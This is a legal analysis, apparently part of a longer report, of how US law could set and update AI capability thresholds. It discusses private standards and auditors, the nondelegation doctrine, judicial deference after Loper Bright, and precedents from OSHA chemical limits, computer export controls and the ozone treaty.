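Private standards can become binding American law through a well-tested method called incorporation by reference. An agency names a standard in its rule, and the standard binds people as if the agency had printed it in the Federal Register. For example, the Commerce Department might require developers to test their models' hacking ability according to the 2027 edition of a private standard. Because officials would have proposed that edition, heard objections and adopted it themselves, the private nondelegation doctrine should not prevent this.

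The Office of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation, and its rules limit each approval to one edition. If the standards body improved its test in 2028, the 2027 edition would stay in force until the department amended its rule, which usually requires another round of notice and comment.

Federal policy favours private standards. A 1995 statute requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and the White House budget office explains how in OMB Circular A-119. The body that writes the standard should be open to those affected, balance their interests, hear appeals and work by general agreement. A body made up only of AI developers would probably not meet the balance requirement.

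The circular also leaves agencies the power to decide how much risk is acceptable, while encouraging them to use consensus standards for the test methods that show whether a product is within that limit. A capability threshold combines both kinds of decision. For AI, the Commerce Department could set the attacker's budget and the passing score in its own rule and take the testing procedure from the standard.

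People also disagree about who may read these standards without paying. Standards bodies say that sales fund their work. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Public.Resource.Org, one of the groups behind the EU case on access, could post incorporated standards online for non-commercial use. The court treated this as fair use and did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. The Pro Codes Act, a proposal in Congress, would let standards bodies keep the copyright if they made the text free to read online.

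Secret tests fit badly into this system because the statute requires incorporated material to be reasonably available to the people it affects. An agency that incorporated the method but kept the tasks secret would face the same objection as a European standards body that did so.

### An IVO that advises

Suppose an IVO recommends strong safeguards after finding that a model breaks into defended networks in 30% of its attempts, but only the Commerce Secretary can require those safeguards. This arrangement is the safest way to use a private auditor because the recommendation has no legal force until an official adopts it.

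The July FRONTIER Act comes close to this design. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and only the Secretary could then restrict the model on that ground. The IVO could ask for a developer's unredacted records at any time. If the developer refused, the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would seek the penalty. The horse-racing Authority, by contrast, can issue its own subpoenas and bring its own lawsuits. The Under Secretary could also revoke an IVO's licence, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission can end FINRA's role.

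A developer could still challenge the July bill on the ground that a bad report from an IVO could alarm customers and insurers immediately. In Consumers' Research, by contrast, the Court observed that the company's forecasts had no legal or even practical effect until the FCC acted. This difference probably isn't enough to invalidate the bill's design, since publishing an opinion isn't the same as regulating someone.

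The power to make corrective action mandatory is more worrying. If the Under Secretary's rules required a developer to do whatever its IVO advised, the IVO would be giving orders. The rules would be much safer if a recommendation became binding only after the Under Secretary adopted it.

The MONITOR Act also appears to fit the advisory design, because IVOs would test models and the government would approve each release. It would probably still fit even if officials followed the IVO nearly every time.

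These separation-of-powers limits apply to federal power, so they wouldn't prevent Illinois from relying on private auditors starting in 2028. But due process also protects developers against states, so a state law that let one company's employees audit a rival could face the objection from Carter Coal.

### An IVO that can block a release

If a law barred developers from releasing a model without an IVO's certificate, a refusal would take effect before anyone in government had agreed with it. The developer might be able to appeal to the Commerce Department, but if the model would earn $10 million a day and the appeal took 60 days (both figures are invented), the developer would lose $600 million in revenue even if it won. This after-the-fact review would probably not make the law constitutional under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, though a full and fresh review by an official might be enough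 under the Sixth Circuit's.

Private laboratories already keep products off the market, and a defender of the design could cite them as a precedent. Federal workplace rules require a recognised laboratory to certify certain electrical equipment, and an accepted laboratory must test children's toys before they go on sale. But those laboratories check products against requirements that the government has adopted. An IVO would be doing similar work if it applied an official threshold of 20%, but if it chose its own score, it would be deciding how much danger the public should accept.

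The Supreme Court has long disliked private vetoes with no standard behind them. In Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge (1928), it struck down a Seattle ordinance under which a home for elderly poor people needed the consent of nearby property owners, who could refuse for selfish reasons or for no reason. An IVO, by contrast, would have to follow its approved plan. A developer could also try another IVO, which makes a refusal less final but weakens the check.

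Congress could strengthen this design by having officials set the score and decide appeals quickly. It could also bar an IVO from having a financial stake in a rival developer. The horse-racing law keeps people with financial interests in the horses off the Authority's board, and the Fifth Circuit relied on such provisions when it rejected the due process claim. The surest fix would be to have a refusal take effect only after an official confirmed it, but that would return the IVO to an advisory role.

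A private gatekeeper also raises a question under the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers. Officers hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority under federal law. Reason Foundation's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* argues that the Authority's members meet this test even if they are nominally private. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, made a similar argument on 3 December. If the Supreme Court agreed, the people who run an IVO with blocking power might need a government appointment, while those who run an advisory IVO would face much less legal risk.

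The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument. It asked whether Congress had created the body by a special law to pursue government goals, and whether the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Authority met none of these conditions, and neither would an ordinary auditing firm. A single national IVO that Congress created and the Commerce Department staffed would probably count as part of the government. Creating one might be the safer way to give an auditor blocking power, provided that Congress had its directors properly appointed.

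### Whatever test is current

A hacking test can go out of date within months, so waiting for an agency to update its rule is frustrating. Congress might therefore require strong safeguards for any model that reaches the passing score on whatever test a named standards body currently publishes. Agencies can't do this through ordinary incorporation by reference, because the Federal Register's rules limit them to one edition of a standard, but that limit doesn't bind Congress.

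This design is the most vulnerable of the three to a private nondelegation challenge. Suppose the standard required safeguards at a 20% success rate and the committee later raised the threshold to 40%. The law would no longer require safeguards for a model that scored 30%, even though no official had agreed to the change. The Fifth Circuit struck down the original horse-racing law even though it had the FTC check that new rules were consistent with the statute. If developers' employees sat on the committee, a smaller company could also argue that its competitors were writing its legal duties, as in Carter Coal.

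Congress could reply that it chose the standards body and can repeal the law at any time. Some state courts have accepted laws that refer to changing private standards, particularly where the standard also serves a purpose apart from the law, as accreditation of professional schools does. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a test of AI hacking ability that a committee wrote because the statute called for one.

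American toy law offers a middle course. In 2008 Congress made a private toy-safety standard mandatory and provided for revisions to take effect automatically. A revision becomes binding 180 days after the standards body notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the Commission decides within 90 days that the change doesn't improve safety. Consumers' Research suggests that an agency's silence can count as approval if the agency had a real chance to object.

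An AI version would need a broader veto than the toy law provides. The Commerce Department might accept that a new test was better than the old one but think 40% was far too lenient, and it should be able to reject or change the score for that reason alone. Congress could also shorten the waiting period to 30 days to keep up with new models, but the department would then need staff who could judge a hacking test that quickly.

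## What changed when US courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of statutes?

Even if Congress may lawfully leave a capability threshold to an agency, a developer can argue in court that Congress didn't do so, or that the agency has misread the statute. Until June 2024, the agency won that argument if the statute was unclear and its reading was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, so a court is much more likely to uphold a threshold if Congress has expressly told the agency to set it.

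### Chevron and Loper Bright

The old rule came from Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, but Congress hadn't specified whether a source was a whole factory or each machine inside it. The EPA chose the whole factory, so a company could install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

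The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's choice using a two-step test. A judge first had to decide whether Congress had settled the precise point and, if so, follow Congress's decision. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The agency could also change its reading later.

The cases that ended this rule, Loper Bright v. Raimondo and Relentless v. Department of Commerce, concerned who pays for observers on herring boats. A federal statute lets the government require fishing boats to carry observers. It requires boats in some fisheries to pay for them but doesn't mention herring. The fisheries agency decided that it could require herring boats to pay too, up to $710 a day, and two appeals courts deferred to it. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled Chevron by six votes to three and sent both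 cases back.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". In his view, even a difficult statute has one best reading, and "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". An agency's reading no longer binds judges, but they should still consider it. Under Skidmore v. Swift (1944), it carries more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

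Roberts added that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion. Congress can tell an agency to define a term, to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or to regulate under a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of his examples is a nuclear law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could write an AI threshold in almost the same words.

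Because Loper Bright interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, it doesn't apply to every AI threshold. State courts follow their own rules when they review state regulators. Congress also exempted export controls from the act's provisions on judicial review, so the decision might not help a developer challenge restrictions like those on Claude Fable 5.

### Justice Kagan's AI bill

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Relentless v Department of Commerce oral arguments* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example to defend Chevron deference. She asked the fishing companies' lawyer, Roman Martinez, to imagine that Congress had passed an AI bill with many delegations to an agency. The bill would still have gaps, she said, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on AI. Kagan thought Congress would want those gaps filled by people who understand AI and report to an elected president,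 rather than by judges, who she said "don't even know what the questions are".

Martinez replied that Congress can give agencies some room to make AI policy, but that courts must interpret the law once Congress has written it. He agreed with Justice Neil Gorsuch that judges shouldn't decide policy questions about AI. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that judges could avoid deciding them, since many disputes about an unclear word are really disputes about policy.

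Kagan returned to AI in her dissent, where she expected courts to "play a commanding role" on matters including the rules that will constrain its development. Justice Clarence Thomas, who voted to overrule Chevron, is also wary of that role. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Needs Congress to Help on AI, Clarence Thomas Says* (2026) reports that he told a Texas audience in April, "I don't even know what that is," and called for clearer legislation.

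### Law, policy and fact

Martinez used colours to explain where the court's job ends. If a statute lets an agency pick red, blue or green, the agency chooses among them, but a court decides whether pink counts as red. For AI, the division might look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | How a court reviews the agency's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the statute | Does "capability" include what a model can do only with outside software? | The court decides for itself, though the agency may persuade it |
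| Policy choice within a delegation | Should duties begin at a 2% or a 20% success rate? | The court checks that the agency stayed within its power and gave good reasons |
| Technical fact | How often does this model break into the test network? | The court checks that the evidence reasonably supports the finding |

Courts usually review an agency's policy choices to check that they are not "arbitrary and capricious". The leading case is Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The federal car safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts because it expected manufacturers to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone, since a weakness in the belts did not justify giving up on airbags. Under this standard, an agency must weigh the factors Congress told it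 to weigh, address the important parts of the problem and give an explanation that fits the evidence.

Judges apply the same standard to most technical findings in rulemaking. After a formal hearing, they ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the finding, a test that is about as lenient. In Baltimore Gas v. Natural Resources Defense Council, a 1983 case on nuclear waste, the Court held that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A department that estimates how much an AI model could help an attacker could rely on that case.

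Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025) shows how lenient review can be after Loper Bright. A federal board had approved a railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, but an appeals court held that the board's environmental report should have covered the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse, though only four joined Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion, according to Oyez. Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* (2025) quotes Kavanaugh's opinion, which says courts should defer when an agency "exercises discretion granted by a statute" but not when it interprets one. Kavanaugh told judges not to micromanage discretionary choices that fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

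But an agency with clear authority can still lose in court if it doesn't explain its decision properly. The day before Loper Bright, in Ohio v. EPA, the Court voted five to four to pause an air pollution plan for 23 states. Lawsuits had already removed about half the states from the plan, and the EPA hadn't properly explained why its figures would still make sense for the rest. A department that set an AI threshold and ignored a good objection from a developer could lose for the same reason.

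### "Dangerous capabilities", with and without a definition

Suppose Congress bans the release of AI models with "dangerous capabilities" and lets the Secretary of Commerce make rules to carry out the ban. It could write the ban in two ways:

- Clause A doesn't explain "dangerous capabilities".
- Clause B adds "as defined by the Secretary by rule", and tells the Secretary to weigh the chance that attacks succeed, the harm they would do, the cost of a ban to developers and users, and the model's value to people defending networks.

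The Secretary issues a rule covering any model that breaks into a particular defended network at least once in 50 attempts. A developer sues after its model succeeds exactly once.

Under Clause A, the department would probably have won before 2024, because Chevron required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The statute is ambiguous because Congress didn't specify how often a model must succeed. One success in 50 is a reasonable threshold, because an attacker can keep trying and may need to get in only once.

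Today the judge has to choose the better reading. The developer would argue that a capability is something a model can do reliably, so a single success doesn't demonstrate one. The department would argue that Congress wanted to prevent break-ins, and that a single break-in is enough to do the damage. The developer would win even if the judge found its reading only slightly better.

The department could argue that "dangerous" in Clause A is a flexible word like "appropriate", and that Congress therefore left the choice to the Secretary. That might work, but Roberts's examples of flexible wording refer to the judgement or findings of the head of an agency, and Clause A doesn't mention the Secretary's judgement.

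The department has a better argument under Seven County. The environmental statute in that case requires a "detailed" report. Kavanaugh wrote that courts decide what "detailed" means, but that the agency largely decides whether a particular report is detailed enough. By analogy, a court might define "dangerous capabilities" in general terms and let the department decide whether a particular model has them. In Relentless, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested a similar split for deciding whether a product is a drug or a dietary supplement, and Martinez largely agreed.

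The department might therefore do better under Clause A if it judged models one at a time instead of issuing a general rule. Loper Bright leaves some room for this. It discusses a 1944 case in which the Court deferred to a labour board's finding that newspaper sellers were "employees", and explains that the board was applying a statutory word to particular facts. But judging models individually is slow, and developers couldn't tell in advance how their models would be judged. A court also might not extend Kavanaugh's reasoning to a ban on releasing models, because the ban restricts private companies, whereas the environmental statute regulates what an agency must write in its own report.

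If the Secretary lost under Clause A, the ruling could also fix the threshold for years. If the Supreme Court held that a model is "capable" only of what it can do more often than not, the Secretary couldn't lower the threshold when attacks became cheaper. Under Loper Bright, a statute's meaning doesn't change after Congress enacts it, so Congress would have to amend the law.

Under Clause B, the case would be mostly about the Secretary's reasons. The judge would still decide what the clause means, but its best reading is that Congress told the Secretary to choose the threshold. The developer could not win just by showing that "capable" usually means something stricter. It would have to show that the Secretary had no power to set the threshold at one success in 50 attempts, or did not have good enough reasons for doing so.

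The developer has a good argument that the test result depends partly on chance. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 50, so one of two identical models might be banned and the other exempt. The Secretary would need to answer this, perhaps by explaining that missing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one, and by offering a retest. The Secretary could justify the choice of 50 attempts with evidence of what an attacker can afford. At $168 each, for example, they would cost $8,400.

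If the Secretary ignored the model's value to defenders, the developer should win, because Congress listed that factor. But the court would normally send the rule back to the Secretary, who could adopt the same threshold again with a better explanation.

Clause B also limits how the Secretary can define "dangerous capabilities". If the Secretary defined them as training with more than 10²⁵ operations, a developer could object that computation isn't a capability, and the judge would decide the question without deferring to the Secretary. The Secretary would have a better chance with a rule that used computation only to decide which models to test.

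Clause B carries less constitutional risk than a clause telling courts to defer to the Secretary on every unclear word in an AI law, because Clause B delegates one specific choice. Kagan asked Martinez whether Congress could restore Chevron by statute, and he thought the Constitution forbade it. Loper Bright didn't decide the point, but Thomas and Gorsuch both wrote that Chevron had constitutional defects.

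### When a rule is too important for vague wording

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance needs clear authorisation from Congress. The Court has used the doctrine to reject a limit on power plant emissions that would have moved electricity generation away from coal (West Virginia v. EPA, 2022) and the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt (Biden v. Nebraska, 2023). In West Virginia, the Court gave weight to the fact that the EPA relied on a rarely used part of an old statute for a programme that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact.

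Learning Resources v. Trump, the tariff case of February 2026, left the major questions doctrine in some doubt. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that relied on it. These three justices expected Congress to delegate a power as central as taxation "clearly", according to the law firm Venable (2026). Kagan, Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

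The doctrine could still stop an AI rule. All three dissenters in the tariff case had joined the majority in West Virginia, and Kavanaugh's main reason for not applying the doctrine to tariffs was that they concern foreign affairs. That exception would apply less clearly to a rule about releasing models to American customers. However, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog concludes from the tariff opinions that most justices want more than an issue's importance before they apply the doctrine.

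A capability rule under a new AI statute should therefore be fairly safe, even if it affects a huge industry. The power would not be unexpected if Congress passed the law to regulate dangerous models, and Clause B would also give the clear authorisation that the doctrine requires. Clause A is riskier because, if counting one success in 50 attempts as enough would ban every leading model, a judge could doubt that Congress meant to do that with two undefined words.

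The doctrine is a bigger threat to rules that rest on older laws. Suppose the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence for every new frontier model, including those for domestic customers. A developer could argue that Congress had written a law about exports and had since failed to pass several bills to license AI. The same argument would apply if the administration cited an old statute to enforce its demand that developers hire outside auditors by 31 December. Restricting a single model on national security grounds is closer to the export law's purpose, so the controls on Fable 5 would be harder to challenge this way.

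### What lower courts have done

Loper Bright matters most in the lower courts. The Supreme Court hadn't deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, but lower courts kept doing so until Loper Bright overruled Chevron, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024).

Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker examined over 1,500 agency readings of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013, while Chevron was still in force. Agencies won 77% of the time when judges applied Chevron, 56% under Skidmore and less than 40% when judges gave no deference. The gap probably overstates Chevron's effect, because judges may have refused to apply it when the agency's case was weak. The Congressional Research Service says courts could make up for the loss of Chevron by giving more weight to Skidmore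 or by finding more readily that a statute delegates authority to the agency.

Decisions since 2024 have gone both ways, and the wording of the statute has mattered a great deal. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The FCC had changed its mind several times about whether broadband was a "telecommunications service", and courts had deferred to opposite answers. This time, the judges decided for themselves that it wasn't. A court could do roughly the same to an AI threshold under Clause A.

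A case about overtime pay is closer to Clause B. Federal law exempts executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime rules, with those terms "defined and delimited" by the Labor Secretary. The department exempts only those who earn at least $684 a week, although the statute doesn't mention salary. A fast-food restaurant operator in Texas challenged this minimum, but in September 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld it in Mayfield v. Department of Labor because Congress had expressly delegated the power to define the terms.

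The Fifth Circuit also warned that if a stand-in such as salary often produces a different result from the test Congress chose, the agency is replacing the statute's terms instead of defining them. Two months later, a federal judge in Texas struck down an increase that would have raised the minimum salary to $1,128 a week, because a minimum that high would make many employees' duties irrelevant. An AI regulator that relied on compute, or on a benchmark only loosely connected to real attacks, could face the same objection.

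Agencies can also win without an express delegation. In Bondi v. VanDerStok (March 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule treating some gun kits as firearms. The statute covers weapons that someone can "readily" convert to fire, and a person who had never seen one of the kits had built a working gun from it in 21 minutes. The Court read the statute for itself and held that at least some kits qualified, but it left harder cases for later. Similarly, a court might easily uphold a rule under Clause A for a model that breaks in every time, without deciding whether the rule can cover one that succeeds once in 50 attempts.

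### How large is the change?

*Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) describes a wide disagreement among legal scholars about the effects of Loper Bright. Steve Vladeck expected the ruling to destabilise regulation for years. Adrian Vermeule argued that the Court had mostly renamed Chevron, since judges would still defer whenever they found a delegation. *The Great Unsettling* (Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters, 2025) warned against overreacting.

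Hickman and Wildermuth take a middle position. They think judges should first look at the words that give an agency its power. If Congress tells an agency to decide something specific, a court should check only that the agency reasoned properly and stayed within its limits. If Congress only lets the agency make the rules needed to carry out a law, the court should interpret the law's terms itself. This approach would protect the threshold under Clause B but not under Clause A, which gives the Secretary only a general power to make rules.

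I find this more convincing than either extreme, partly because it fits the overtime and net neutrality cases. It also suggests which parts of the July FRONTIER Act would hold up best in court. The bill expressly tells the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to choose any higher compute threshold, so a judge should mostly review the reasons for the new figure. It is much less clear on whether the Under Secretary may set one capability threshold for all developers. Under Chevron, a court might have upheld a broad reading of that wording if it was reasonable, but now the Under Secretary would have to convince a judge that it was the best reading.

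## Have delegated thresholds kept up with technology in other fields?

The main argument for delegating a capability threshold is that an agency can update it faster than a legislature can. Three older delegations show how this has worked. US workplace regulators have set limits on chemicals in the air since 1971, and most of those limits have stayed the same for 55 years. American presidents repeatedly changed a performance threshold for exported computers in the 1990s, and it rose almost a thousandfold in eight years. The countries in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty.

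### Chemicals in workplace air

In 1970 Congress gave the Secretary of Labor the power to set workplace safety standards, a power the Secretary exercises through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). For the first two years, OSHA could turn existing federal and consensus standards into law without public comment. In 1971 it used this shortcut to adopt about 425 limits on chemicals in workplace air. OSHA explains that most of them came from rules for government contractors. Those rules had copied a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association.

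Once the shortcut expired, OSHA had to propose each new limit, take comments, hold a hearing if asked, and support the limit with evidence. By 1988 it had finished only 24 standards for particular substances. It warned that at that pace it would need decades to review the chemicals already in use and would never keep up with new ones.

OSHA therefore tried to update the whole list at once. In January 1989 it issued a single rule for 428 substances, which lowered 212 limits, added 164 and left 52 unchanged. About 90% of the final limits matched ACGIH's recommendations at the time. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 major OSHA standards issued between 1981 and 2010. The 1989 rule was completed the fastest, in 15 months.

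Industry groups sued because they thought OSHA had too little evidence, and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, sued because it thought many of the limits were too weak. In the 1992 opinion reproduced in Justia's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, deferred to OSHA under Chevron on whether it could combine hundreds of substances in one rule. But the court held that each limit had to "stand independently", so for every chemical OSHA had to show that existing exposure posed a significant risk, that the new limit would reduce it, and that each affected industry could achieve and afford the change.

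OSHA had not done this. It cited no studies for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, it compared dry cleaners' costs with the sales and profits of a whole sector that included barbers and funeral services, which made the costs look small. The court struck down all 428 limits, which OSHA had estimated would together prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year.

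The AFL-CIO had asked for stricter limits, but the ruling restored the laxer ones from 1971. In 2015, 95% of OSHA's limits still dated from 1971, according to a trade-press report, ISHN's *OSHA* (2015). OSHA itself calls many of them "outdated and inadequate". It publishes newer figures from ACGIH and others beside its own and recommends that employers consider using them, but it can't enforce them as limits.

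Updating the limit for even a well-studied hazard could take decades. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee in 2012 that OSHA still hadn't adopted a silica dust limit that experts had recommended in 1974. OSHA tightened its limit in 2016.

ACGIH had kept revising its list. By 1988 it recommended new or stricter limits for more than 400 substances, but the law still contained figures from the list's 1968 edition. An AI rule that incorporated one edition of a private standard could become outdated in the same way.

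An AI agency would deal with only a handful of developers, while OSHA covers more than eight million worksites and has to study costs industry by industry. But the AI agency would have less time to update its thresholds. Benzene is as poisonous today as it was in 1971, so an old limit becomes outdated only when scientists learn more about the chemical or employers find better ways to control it. A hacking test becomes outdated whenever developers release much better models. And if the agency set thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control in a single rule, a court might require separate evidence for each, as one did for OSHA's chemicals.

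### Computers for export

The computer threshold moved much faster. The United States requires a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries, because armies can use them to design weapons. In the 1990s the Commerce Department measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the president decided how many MTOPS a computer could have before its exporter needed a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give the successive figures:

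| Announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The table's figures from 1995 onward are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers there faced lower thresholds until 2000.

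The president had little choice but to raise the threshold. A typical new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold, so under the old threshold exporting ordinary office computers would have required a licence. Computer companies also lobbied for increases, and the last increase in the table began with a letter from an industry coalition. There were few procedural hurdles, because export rules were exempt from notice-and-comment rulemaking and still are.

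In the defence act for 1998, Congress tried to slow the loosening of export controls on computers. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia, and needed a licence if one of four departments objected within ten days. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. The justification had to cover whether foreign companies sold similar computers, their potential military uses and how those uses would affect national security.

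The waiting period delayed increases but did not prevent them. Congress could stop an increase only by passing a new law. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in October 2000, and the increase announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 controls.

The written justifications were poor. GAO (1999) found that the first did not fully meet the act's requirements. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 justification covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers up to the new threshold. The justification for the January 2002 increase predicted that ten companies would be selling machines of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. GAO checked with all ten, and its *Export Controls* (2002) reported that only one was making them. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied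 foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

The measure itself was also flawed. By 2000, people could link cheap, unrestricted computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence threshold for a single machine was 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid way to decide which computers needed a licence. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments had reached a similar conclusion in 1995. But the countries that coordinate these export controls did not agree on a replacement until December 2005. In the meantime, presidents announced five more increases to the threshold.

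This is the closest precedent for the compute thresholds in AI law. A limit on single machines did not cover the computing power that buyers could get from clusters. Similarly, a count of training operations leaves out computation that makes reasoning models more capable. The EU or the US could have the same problem even if it kept its compute threshold up to date.

The case is less informative about capability thresholds, because officials could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its specifications, while an AI agency would have to run tests and decide how much effort to put into them. Every change in the table also loosened the controls, so the record shows that a president can quickly free companies from a duty, but not that an agency could impose one as quickly.

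### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in fridges and spray cans. Its member governments can change these limits in two ways. An *adjustment* tightens the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. An *amendment* can make other changes, such as adding a new chemical.

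Governments try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If that fails, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment binds every member without ratification, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them. An amendment, by contrast, takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it, and it binds only those countries.

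In June 1990, governments meeting in London adopted both an adjustment and an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The adjustment took effect in March 1991, after about eight months, and the amendment in August 1992, after about 25 months. An amendment can take far longer to take effect in a particular country. Governments agreed in 2016 to an amendment adding hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

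The adjustments tightened the limits considerably. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their CFC production and use by the end of the 1990s. The London adjustment required them to stop almost completely by 2000, and another in November 1992 brought the deadline forward to 1996. The treaty also requires governments to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels.

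In the United States, an adjustment takes effect through domestic law. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up its own schedule if the treaty's schedule becomes faster. The EPA issued a rule with the 1996 date in December 1993, about a year after governments had agreed on that date.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered the limits of this arrangement in NRDC v. EPA (2006), a case about methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Industrialised countries had to stop producing it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the treaty's members agreed on. The members allowed some American uses to continue and called on countries to draw on existing stocks before making more. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA, arguing that it had allowed more new production than those decisions permitted.

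The court held that the decisions were political commitments between governments that American judges could not enforce as law. If they were enforceable, it reasoned, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or let other countries help amend a treaty without the Senate's consent, and both would raise serious constitutional questions. The ruling was about decisions on exemptions, so it did not settle the legal status of formal adjustments.

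Suppose Congress required strong safeguards for any AI model above a threshold that an international group of AI safety institutes updated every year. After NRDC v. EPA, an American court might refuse to enforce an update that no American official had adopted. Congress could avoid the problem by telling the Commerce Department to consider each update and adopt it by rule, much as the EPA does with the ozone schedule. That would take longer, though the department could start from a threshold experts had already agreed on.

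Limiting CFCs under the treaty was also easier than setting AI thresholds would be. Inspectors can measure CFCs in tonnes, and the few companies that made most of them were developing substitutes. Governments also aimed to reduce CFC production to zero, which nobody proposes for AI capabilities, so they could argue about dates without having to agree on a permanently safe level of production.

### What went with timely updating

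Three cases can't establish a general rule, and these aren't representative. OSHA's limits are a well-known failure and the Montreal Protocol is a well-known success. The computer threshold has an unusually full record because Congress was already worried about it and kept asking for audits. A fair test would take every threshold that legislatures delegated in some period and compare how often those changed with how often legislatures updated the thresholds they kept in statute. Legislatures might well do worse. Congress, for example, hasn't changed the $500,000 revenue figure in American wage law since setting it in 1989.

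Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Nine of the 58 OSHA standards that GAO studied had timetables set by Congress or a court, and they took about 55 months on average. The other 49 averaged about 100 months, calculated from GAO's overall average of 93. The deadlines may not explain all of the difference, because Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine. In 2000, for example, Congress gave OSHA six months to revise a rule on needle injuries and let it skip public comments. OSHA had also already started work on that revision.

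Even 55 months would be far too slow for hacking tests. The July FRONTIER Act does better by requiring a review of its compute threshold every two years, but the official could finish each review on time without changing the threshold.

What happens if nobody acts also matters. OSHA's old limits stay in force, which saves employers money and leaves workers to push for a change. The old computer threshold would also have stayed in force, but it hurt computer companies, which had the money and contacts to get it raised. The methyl bromide ban applied unless governments agreed to an exemption, so people who wanted to keep using the gas had to argue for one.

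A fixed compute threshold for AI hurts developers as their training runs grow, so they have reason to press for a higher one. Pressure to raise a threshold doesn't always work. France and Germany have called for the EU to raise its figure, but it is still 10²⁵. But if more efficient training makes models below the threshold dangerous, no company gains by asking for a lower one. A law could correct this by lowering the threshold on a set schedule unless an official found good reason not to.

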